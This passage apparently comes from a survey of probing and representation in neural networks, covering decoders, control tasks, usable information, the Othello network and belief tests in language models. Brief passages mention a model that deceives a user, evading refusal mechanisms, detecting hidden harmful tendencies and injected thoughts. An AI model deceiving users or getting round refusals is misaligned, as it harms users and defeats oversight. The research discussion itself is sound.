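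BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about English from a perfect decoder but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They doubted that the number of layers in the decoder could measure it, because a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is large enough. Their experiments covered eleven languages, and in only five of them strong decoders got more information about parts of speech from BERT than from a fixed vector for each word. In some of the others, BERT seemed to contain less information than the fixed vectors, which is impossible in theory and happened because the decoders had limited training data.

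The two sides were answering different questions: in terms of Baker and colleagues' three levels, an unrestricted decoder tests whether a state carries information, while a restricted one tests whether the information is in a usable format. Pimentel and colleagues were right that an arbitrary restriction gives a poor estimate of the information, but their proof also shows why hardly anyone studying a network wants that estimate.

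A later, more technical objection to control tasks is that a high score may reflect the state as well as the decoder's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a decoder based on prompting the language model itself got 74.48% of random labels right, although other tests suggested that this decoder could learn little on its own. The state can contribute to the score because it carries information about which word is present, and the random label depends only on the word.

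### The length of a decoder's description

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's states for a million words, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible labels and no help from the states, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If a decoder reads the states and gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, Alice can send that label in 1 bit. If the probability is 1/8, she needs 3 bits. Bob needs the decoder too, so the measure is the total number of bits Alice uses to send the labels and a description of the decoder.

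Alice can also avoid sending the decoder. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same decoder on them. She then uses that decoder to send the next batch in fewer bits, and they retrain after every batch. The message is short if the decoder needs few examples to become accurate. Voita and Titov found that the two methods gave similar results.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a powerful decoder that had two hidden layers. The lengths below are for the first method, in thousands of bits:

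| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Layer 0 has one fixed vector for each word, whatever the sentence. The random labels are also fixed for each word, but the real label of a word like "love" depends on whether it is used as a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the decoder on this layer, and accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore conclude that layer 0 represents the random labels better than the real ones. But the description was shorter for the real labels in all ten versions, because the random labels need a much more complicated decoder.

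This method measures the effort of describing or learning a decoder, whereas Kirsh's measures the effort of using it, so information could be easy to extract by one measure and hard by the other. A table of random labels takes a long time to write down, but looking up a word in it is quick. Finding a seventeenth root by trial multiplication can be described in one sentence, but it takes 64 multiplications in Kirsh's example.

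### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made the choice of decoder part of the definition of information. The definition starts from prediction loss, which is −log₂ *p* bits when a decoder gives the right answer a probability of *p*. The loss is 0 bits when *p* = 1 and 1 bit when *p* = 1/2.

To define usable information, we first choose a family *V* of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. We then find the lowest average loss that any decoder in *V* can achieve when it predicts *Y* without the state *X*, and the lowest it can achieve with *X*. The usable information is the difference:

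I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | ∅) is the best loss without the state and H_V(Y | X) is the best loss with it. Subtracting the second from the first solves the problem of the blank card in Kirsh's example, because a creature that can always answer "5" already has zero loss without the state and so gets no usable information from the question.

For example, suppose *X* is a pair of random bits and *Y* is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Without *X*, a decoder does best by giving each answer a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit.

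A linear decoder multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses a smooth curve to convert the total into a probability. Neither bit on its own makes either answer more likely, and the best weights are zero, so the decoder still gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Its loss is still 1 bit, so the usable information is 0 bits.

A decoder with a hidden layer can first compute whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are:

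| First bit | Second bit | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the third column minus the fourth gives the exclusive-or. This decoder can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit.

If the network itself computes the third and fourth columns in its next layer, a linear decoder gets 1 bit about *Y* from that layer, although it got none from the layer before. The Shannon information about *Y*, which puts no limit on the decoder, is 1 bit in both layers. The new layer even has less information about *X*, because it no longer distinguishes 0, 1 from 1, 0.

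Small changes to the decoder family also matter. One decoder compares a weighted sum of the original bits with a threshold and can output any probability on each side. It can separate 0, 0 from the other three cases, which gives about 0.31 bits of information. People might call both this decoder and the one with the smooth curve "linear".

In Xu and colleagues' example, deciphering an encrypted message creates usable information for any reader with realistic computing power. If *V* contains every possible decoder, usable information equals the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues wanted to measure.

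Kirsh's measure is the amount of work needed to extract given information, whereas usable information is the amount of information that a permitted family of decoders can extract. Usable information therefore makes precise the claim that explicitness depends on the consumer, provided that someone can say which family of decoders matches the consumer. Xu and colleagues do not say how to choose this family for a particular brain or network. Their definition also uses the best decoder in the family, however hard it is to find. Voita and Titov's method takes that difficulty into account.

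### Whether two networks represent things in the same way

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) used this measure to compare networks. They call two layers functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about the task that the other lacks, and representationally similar if a permitted decoder can reconstruct each from the other.

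Another network might compute exclusive-or with one unit for "only the first bit is 1" and another for "only the second bit is 1". Adding these units gives the right answer, so for this task its layer is as good as the one in the table. But its layer does not distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1, and the layer in the table does not distinguish 0, 1 from 1, 0, so no decoder can reconstruct either layer from the other.

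Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks. They tested functional similarity by training a simple map from one layer to the other and running the rest of the second network on the result. The map often worked much better in one direction than in the other, because a layer can discard information that an earlier one still has.

The tests of representational similarity allowed first only rotations, then rotations with uniform rescaling, and then any linear map plus a constant. Similarity rose with each larger family, as it must mathematically. Two layers can therefore look different to an observer limited to a few transformations and nearly identical to one allowed more. Some standard similarity scores are defined without a decoder, but in the simpler networks two of them closely tracked the results for rotations with rescaling, so anyone who uses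 these scores has in effect chosen a family of decoders.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case where the choice of labels changed a representation's apparent format involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

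Li and colleagues then trained decoders to determine from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear decoders were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Decoders with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but only to 25.4% on the untrained network. This comparison made it unlikely that these decoders were computing the board themselves from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

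In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Decoder | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
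| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear decoder cannot compute this combination, even if it can read the owner and the turn separately. It still gets most squares right, largely because about half of them are empty.

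If a researcher had tested only positions with Black to move, "Black" and "mine" would have applied to the same discs. A linear decoder could then have read the colours almost perfectly from the same network and states. Whether colour is linearly decodable therefore depends on the range of situations as well as on the state and the decoder. Similarly, two corners were enough to find a door in Kirsh's building until someone hung the paintings.

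The claim that the network represented the board nonlinearly was therefore incomplete. The format of a representation depends on both the state and the variable being decoded, and "the board" could mean either of two variables. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, but a linear decoder cannot.

This raises the worry that researchers could make almost any representation look linear by inventing suitable labels. For Othello, there are independent reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours". The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the network drew information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's. They also changed the network's predictions by adding the decoder's directions to its activations, which tests whether the network uses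 the state that the decoder finds.

The network may also have a way of finding moves that doesn't use the readable board. For positions late in the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. They suggested that a simpler method might be enough when few squares are empty.

### Current practice

Researchers never agreed on one measure to settle the dispute of 2019 and 2020, but they now normally compare a decoder with a suitable baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, presents control tasks and selectivity as part of the standard method. Researchers now adapt the controls to the particular shortcut a decoder might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), decoders predicted which states from a model's step-by-step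 reasoning would help it solve a task when transplanted. Early states helped more often, so a decoder could have scored well from a state's position alone. To rule this out, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 decoders in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends placing every score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a decoder can get from a simple description of the input, without the network's states. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If the floor is 80% and the ceiling is 100%, a decoder that scores 95% is 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

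Garg used this method to recheck several well-known results. For the language models in the table, the floor came from short sequences of letters or words in the text. For Othello, it came from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips.

| What the decoder predicts | Floor | Decoder's score |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear) | 80% | 74% |
| Othello squares as mine, yours or empty (linear) | 81% | 99% |
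| Whether a translation is correct, after training on statements comparing numbers | 49% | 97% |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status | 92–98% | 94–98% |

The linear decoder for black and white did worse than the simple record of placements, so its score gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The decoder for "mine" and "yours" achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that record. The result about truth is also well supported, because wording learned from comparisons of numbers doesn't help with translations. The result about users' attributes is inconclusive, because the conversations came from role-play written to reveal those attributes, and a decoder could find them in the text whether or not the model represented them.

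A floor depends on which simple description the researcher chooses, just as usable information depends on the family of decoders. Garg therefore suggests stating the comparison before looking at the scores, and reporting several floors if no choice is obvious.

### Features that are easy to miss

A decoder can find only properties that someone has thought to label. To discover what a network represents without choosing labels in advance, researchers often look for the patterns that account for most of the variation in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that this method can mislead researchers about what the network computes.

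In one experiment, a small network learned to output two properties of a string of bits, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. It output both perfectly, even for new strings. Its final step read each property from the last hidden layer with a weighted sum, so a linear decoder could have done the same. Yet the linear property accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

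Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the directions in which activity varies most. Here, the leading directions showed clear clusters for the easy property and little organisation by the hard one. Comparing networks by which inputs produced similar activity was also misleading, because a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property.

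The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. It narrowed when the experimenters trained a network on the hard property first. There are also more ways to compute a nonlinear property than a linear one. For example, the two networks that computed exclusive-or used different hidden units, and each discarded information that the other kept. Comparing their activity could make them look dissimilar even though they give the same answers.

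Lampinen and colleagues take computation on encrypted data as the extreme case. Suppose we encrypt digits like those of the PIN by adding a secret key to each one and dropping any ten that would be carried. With keys 4 and 9, the digit 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 4. A machine that adds 7 and 4 in the same way gets 1. Someone with the keys can add them in the same way to get 3, then subtract 3 from 1, borrowing a ten, to get 8, which is the sum of the original digits. The machine has added 3 and 5, but someone looking inside it would find only 7, 4 and 1.

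This toy scheme works only for addition. Homomorphic encryption schemes let a machine perform any series of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. A decoder with unlimited computing power could recover the original data, but a linear decoder would find almost nothing. A system may therefore be computing with information that a decoder fails to find. Lampinen and colleagues add that such a system could process complex structures systematically, with representations that are compositional only in van Gelder's functional sense.

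They don't conclude that studying representations is useless. The easy property did affect the small network's behaviour, and the networks that looked similar did share some of their computation. They advise describing everything a system does, then checking whether the representations found so far can account for all of it. In the small network, this would have exposed the problem, because the easy property cannot explain correct answers about the hard one. This is much harder for a brain or a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what either can do.

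Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. This gives some reason to expect that brains and trained networks keep information in forms that their later stages can read with little computation. A researcher using a linear decoder may still miss that information if they choose labels that don't match what those stages use.

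## Language models since 2023: evidence that a state is used

Decoders show what information a researcher can extract from a network, but not what the network does with it. To find that out, the researcher can change a state while the network runs and see how the output changes. This is much easier in a language model than in a brain. An electrode excites whatever neurons are near its tip, whereas anyone with a model's weights can set any activation to any value and rerun the same sentence as often as they like.

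Philosophers have tried to say what such experiments would have to show before we could conclude that a state represents something. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria:

1. Information: the model's states during a task carry information about a property of the input.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
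3. Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

One of Harding's examples is a version of BERT that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has states that represent parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

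Harding tests for use by dividing the model at the layer under study into earlier layers, which produce the state, and later layers, which consume it. The researcher makes the property harder to read from the state and checks whether the model does worse. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, Harding uses trained decoders as stand-ins for them. The change must make every plausible decoder less certain about the property. The test therefore depends on which decoders count as plausible, and Harding provisionally suggests those that are linear and no larger than they need to be.

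The change should also leave other information intact. BERT might complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" because it represents "man" as singular. If so, erasing the number information should make "waves" and "wave" about equally likely. But the same activations may also encode the sentence's structure, including that "man" is the subject, and damaging that information could also disrupt the prediction. Harding therefore requires decoders for that other information to work as well after the change as before.

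### States that work like beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked a narrower question: when does a model have a state that marks sentences as true or false and works like a belief? They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
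- Coherence: the state treats rephrasings alike, and marks a sentence and its negation in opposite ways.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the state guides the model's output as a belief would.

A decoder's accuracy alone does not show that a model represents truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained decoders to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Their data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The decoders had apparently detected a property that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Adding negations to the data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Nearly every true sentence suitable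 for a test is also one that most Westerners believe and anyone can check online.

Testing for use is also harder for beliefs than for grammar. If someone edits the state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". With beliefs, the expected effect of an edit depends on the model's other states. Suppose a user wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state. But a model trying to deceive the user would also benefit from accurate beliefs, and the same edit would change its answers differently.

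The uniformity requirement is partly about what researchers can decode. A model that tracked truth in a different way for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call the requirement pragmatic. They add that what counts as a uniform state can change as decoding methods improve. It seems better to treat uniformity as a requirement for finding a model's beliefs than for the model to have them.

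In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the decoders' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Decoders trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. This need not rule out beliefs, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but it leaves some doubt about whether the decoders were tracking truth or something close to it.

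### A map held the wrong way round

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gave conditions for representation in general. A state represents a feature if it meets four conditions, which Yetman calls jointly sufficient without claiming that all are necessary:

1. Information: the state carries information about the feature.
2. Exploitability: the system can use that information.
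3. Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in conditions would not upset.
4. Role: the state is among the causes of that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about what ink the printer had. For a driver who navigates by it, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because the driver doesn't use the information about the ink.

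Shea ties representation to success, because correct representations are supposed to explain why a system succeeds and incorrect ones why it fails. Yetman thinks this requirement is too strong. A driver who lined up the map's compass rose the wrong way round and took only half of the turns the map indicates would get lost as reliably as a competent driver would arrive. It would be absurd to say that only the competent driver has a map.

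The example shows that a representation need not help whoever is using it now. It less clearly refutes Shea, who looks at the past successes that stabilised a behaviour. The lost driver's map has its content because a cartographer made it and other people found their way with it. A state inside a network has no cartographer, but if a network's "left" state had caused right turns throughout training, and those turns had been correct, we would have good reason to say that the state meant "right" all along. So what a state represents may still depend on past success, even if it doesn't depend on present success.

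Yetman also drops Harding's third criterion. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly works well for someone who stays on the highways, so errors in a representation need not explain any failure. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not just how they made one trip.

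| | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state is about | A property of the input | Whether a sentence is true | Any feature |
| How the system uses it | To perform a given task | As a belief | In robust behaviour of a certain kind |
| Separate condition that it could be wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Coherence and uniformity | Not required | Required, by degrees | Not required |

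Yetman accepts that whether behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment, and that explanations in terms of representations depend on context to that extent. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, or she might just take every right turn, which happens to lead to the school from anywhere in her city. This second method is robust as long as she stays in that city and nobody closes a road.

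### Flipping a disc

The Othello network is the clearest case for testing the four conditions. A linear decoder can read from its activations which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", so the activations carry the information. Yetman infers that the network's later layers can exploit this information too, because they are far more complex than the decoder. This shows that the later layers could use the information, but only an intervention can show that they do.

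Li and colleagues trained a second network on games from which they had removed a quarter of all possible lines of play. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its predictions were legal, nearly the same share as for the first network. It could not have done this just by memorising games, because it had never seen many of the positions.

The remaining condition is that the state helps to cause the moves. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a "yours" disc, then a "mine" disc. The player can move to the empty square because this traps the middle disc. If the middle disc were "mine", the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction. Nanda and colleagues flipped such discs in the network's activations by adding a multiple of the decoder's direction at each layer, without changing the list of moves the network had received. The network's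 predictions then fitted the altered board.

Li and colleagues had measured the effect of a similar edit made with their nonlinear decoder. For each position, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12.

The state therefore meets all four conditions, at least in positions where the network relies on it. An edit that had no effect would have been harder to interpret, because a network may have two states that each suffice for the same move. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Both were causes, but preventing only one would not have saved the house. Researchers can't rerun the house fire, but they can rerun the network with each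 state disabled in turn, and then with both disabled.

### Any algorithm and any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interventions that test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they showed that the problem of how powerful a decoder should be also arises for these interventions, even though interventions test what the network does.

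One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm would first work out whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then output the other name. To test whether a language model has a variable for the giver's position, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a reversible map that converts the state of one layer into a new set of numbers, and let some of these numbers stand for the variable.
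2. Run the model on two sentences, one where the giver comes first and one where the giver comes second, and convert both states.
3. Copy the variable's numbers from one sentence into the other, convert the result back into an ordinary state, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether it gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the algorithm's answer. Researchers train the map to maximize this score. They have usually allowed only linear maps, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require this.

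Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit on the map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof makes four assumptions, all mild for language models. It assumes that the inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different states, and that some state of each layer leads to each possible answer.

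The result holds, roughly, because each state identifies its input exactly, so an unlimited map can work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify both sentences, find the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply a state that makes the later layers give that answer. The map therefore determines the answer, and the network only has to produce the final word.

Sutter and colleagues found that even the limited maps used in practice can score highly on networks that haven't learned the task. They tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learned to complete the sentences. Yet nonlinear maps scored 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. On another task, comparing pairs of numbers for equality, the score for an untrained network was over 80%. A random network does not represent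 who gave the mango to whom, so a high score is not enough to show that a model does.

The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In the network trained on the equality task, linear maps scored much lower on the third layer than on the first, which suggested that the variables were no longer easy to find there. The difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

The result of an intervention test therefore depends on which family of maps the researcher permits, just as usable information depends on the family of decoders. A researcher who permits only linear maps may miss information in other formats, but with no restriction on the maps, they can confirm any hypothesis.

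One response is to keep the limit to linear maps. In the largest model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most powerful map scored nearly 100% from the start. This suggests that the linear maps were measuring something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. But even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

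The consumer of a state could supply the missing justification for using linear maps. A layer first takes weighted sums of the state it receives, so a linear map captures what the next layer can access immediately. This is a reason to use linear maps to study what is explicit for the next layer, but not what ten layers together can extract.

Another response is to test the map on new cases, which is a good way to catch a map that has memorised its examples. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, it scored low. However, the maps that scored so well on random networks did work on new sentences with familiar names, so whether the test catches memorisation depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

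In the Othello experiment, the decoder was trained only to read the board, not to change the network's moves, so the edit was an independent test of what the decoder had found. Swaps are a less independent test of a map trained on their results, because the map may have learned during training how to produce the right answers.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend matching each claim to the evidence. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a decoder can predict refusals from a layer, this shows only that the layer contains the information. If changing the layer makes the model refuse, this shows that the change has that effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will survive a new trick for getting round it. They compare a state's hidden structure to magnetism. Two iron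 filings, only one magnetised, look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. What we can discover depends on our tools, but the filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

### Later layers, whole models and translators

Harding's consumer is the part of the model that comes after the state, and the model's wiring determines which part that is. Baker and colleagues point out that one area cannot use a state in another unless that state can affect it in time. In a standard language model, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier words to later ones. Suppose the word "Paris" occurs in the middle of a user's question. The middle-layer states at that word can affect how the model processes every later word. The top-layer state there can affect only the model's guess about the next word of the question, which the system normally discards. A decoder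 might read "capital of France" equally well from the middle and top layers, but only the middle-layer states could contribute to the answer.

The operations available to the later layers also matter. Language models use attention, which compares the states of different words to determine how much information passes between them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention lets a model use relations between states, such as the distance between two vectors. Older recurrent networks compressed all earlier input into one running state and had no operation for comparing the states of different words. The same distance could therefore represent something in a model with attention but nothing in a network that couldn't use it.

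For a state to be a belief, its consumer must be the whole model, because only the whole model does things like recommend an umbrella. A state could be an explicit representation for the next layer without being a belief of the model.

A third possible consumer is another model. Researchers have trained language models to take activations as input in place of words and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported that one such model could identify facts and harmful tendencies that a second model had acquired in later training, even when the text the second model was processing contained no sign of them. The first model had never been trained on activations from a model with such later training. It did better than the best existing method on three of four tasks.

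These results are strong evidence that the information is present in the activations. But the translator is a very powerful decoder and can draw on its own knowledge. Suppose a model is reading the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and the translator reports that it is thinking of George Eliot. The translator may have decoded the author from the activations, or it may have decoded only the question and answered it itself. Giving a similar model the question without the activations would provide the kind of floor that Garg recommends. Editing the supposed George Eliot state and checking whether the first model's answer changes would test whether that model uses the state. Without such tests, we can't rule out that the state is a representation only for the translator, like a brain signal that only an artificial limb responds to.

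A model can also report on its own states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how tests of such reports have improved. Early tests measured only accuracy, so they could not distinguish a model with access to its states from one that guessed from general knowledge about language models. Felix Binder and colleagues therefore compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicted it. The first model did better on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones.

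In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The most successful model noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to Williams and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have since shown that such results establish only that the model can detect a disturbance, not that it has direct access to the added content. A pattern for "bread" would make that word more likely in any answer, so naming the concept is weak evidence of access.

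For now, a model's reports are poor evidence of what its states represent. A model may use a state to produce an answer even if the processes that produce its reports have no access to that state. Similarly, people who learn an artificial grammar can judge new strings correctly without being able to say why.

### The world of a model trained on text

To use any of these tests, we must already know what a state might be about. For a frog, the candidates are things in a pond. A language model in its first stage of training receives only text, so its environment might seem to be the text. On this view, its states represent facts about words, such as which words tend to follow others. On a broader view, its environment also includes the people who wrote the text and the things they wrote about.

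Suppose that by 1750 people on Earth and Twin Earth had written exactly the same sentences about the liquid they call "water", which is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If someone trained identical networks on the two collections in the same way, the networks would end up with the same weights. If their states represent words, they represent the same things, but if they represent the liquid, one network's states are about H₂O and the other's are about XYZ, and nothing inside either network accounts for the difference.

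Harding surveys several ways philosophers have suggested that text could connect a model to the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because the model belongs to the right sort of linguistic community, just as most people can talk about elm trees without being able to recognise one. Ellie Pavlick combines a state's role inside the model with a causal theory of what it refers to. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that the model's task must involve the world, and that training after text prediction can give it such tasks. Harding's own criteria cover properties of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, and so avoid the issue. Yetman also leaves it open.

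The answer matters less for Othello, because a list of moves and the rules together determine the position of every disc. A state that tracks the discs therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list. Sentences do not determine most of the things people write about. For example, a bridge may have fallen however many sentences describe it as standing.

### What training selects for

On a theory like Millikan's, a state's function determines what it represents. Language models did not evolve, but Landau and Keren argue that this need not matter, because learning can also give states functions. Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction would have improved its output. If a state helps the model do well, training tends to keep it. The state then exists partly because of its effects, which is roughly what Millikan requires.

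In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. This supports the claim that the models' states represent something, but it doesn't establish what any particular state represents, and the history of training makes that hard to decide.

The state that decoders read as "true" may correspond to something other than truth, depending on how the model was trained. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote. Keeping track of the truth helps with this in an encyclopedia, but on a forum for people who think that the Earth is flat, it helps more to keep track of what they believe. So when the state improved predictions, it may have had to correspond to what a writer like this one would say. In a later stage of training, people rate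 the model's answers, and the state may have to correspond to what the raters will like. If the training rewards the model for writing programs that run, the state has to correspond to whether they run.

These contents differ, as food and small dark things do in the frog example, and a single state could have been useful in all three stages. Harding notes that it is unclear which stage should count. It is also unclear whether a model learns in the relevant sense when it picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt, since its weights stay the same. Harding adds that selection also works on whole models, because people soon stop using the less successful ones. It is therefore plausible that training gives states functions, but there are often several candidates for what those functions are.

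### Agents with tools

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that language models did no long-term planning and had no robust way of changing the world. Many models now work as agents in environments that respond to their actions. They run programs, edit files and send messages, and then act on the results.

Suppose an agent repairing a program runs a test that fails, but an experimenter fakes the message "all tests passed" on its screen. The agent's resulting state is correct if it represents what is on the screen, but false if it represents whether the program works. If training rewarded the agent for working programs, there is a good case that the state represents whether the program works. States like this one were useful in training because they usually occurred when the program worked, and the messages mattered only as a sign of that.

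Giving a trained model a tool is different from training it with the tool. Suppose a model has only learned to predict text, including records of other people's programming sessions, and someone then connects it to a computer. On a historical theory, its states keep their earlier functions, so at first its "passed" state still concerns what such a record would contain. On a theory based only on current use, the state can represent the program as soon as it starts to guide repairs. Shea's view of Swampman suggests an intermediate position, that the state gradually acquires the new content as the agent acts and learns from the results. If the agent's weights never change, whether the state can acquire that content in this way depends on whether learning within a single session counts.

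Tools also change how much a model has to represent internally. An agent can write a deadline in a file and keep only the file's name in its working state. It can then find the deadline by opening the file, but if it loses access, the same internal state is no longer enough. A researcher who examined only the model's activations would find the file name but not the deadline. Changing the date in the file would change what the agent does, so an intervention can show that the agent uses a vehicle outside the network, just as it can for one inside.

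## Whether dependence on a consumer makes representation a matter of interpretation

The agent's file represents a deadline because the agent's software reads the bits as text. A graphics program could read the same bits as a row of coloured dots. If what a state represents depends on what reads it, and anything can be read in many ways, then perhaps nothing represents anything until somebody decides to treat it as a representation. This would be a problem for cognitive science, which explains behaviour by what brain states represent, because animals such as frogs were catching flies long before anyone was around to interpret their brains.

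Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave the best-known arguments of this kind. They wrote about programs, but the same problem arises for representations, because if we can choose which program a lump of matter is running, we can also choose which symbols it contains.

### A rock and a wall

Putnam's argument, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), is about finite-state automata. These are simple abstract machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock and for a machine that alternates between two states, A and B:

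1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and call the rock's states in those intervals s1 to s7.
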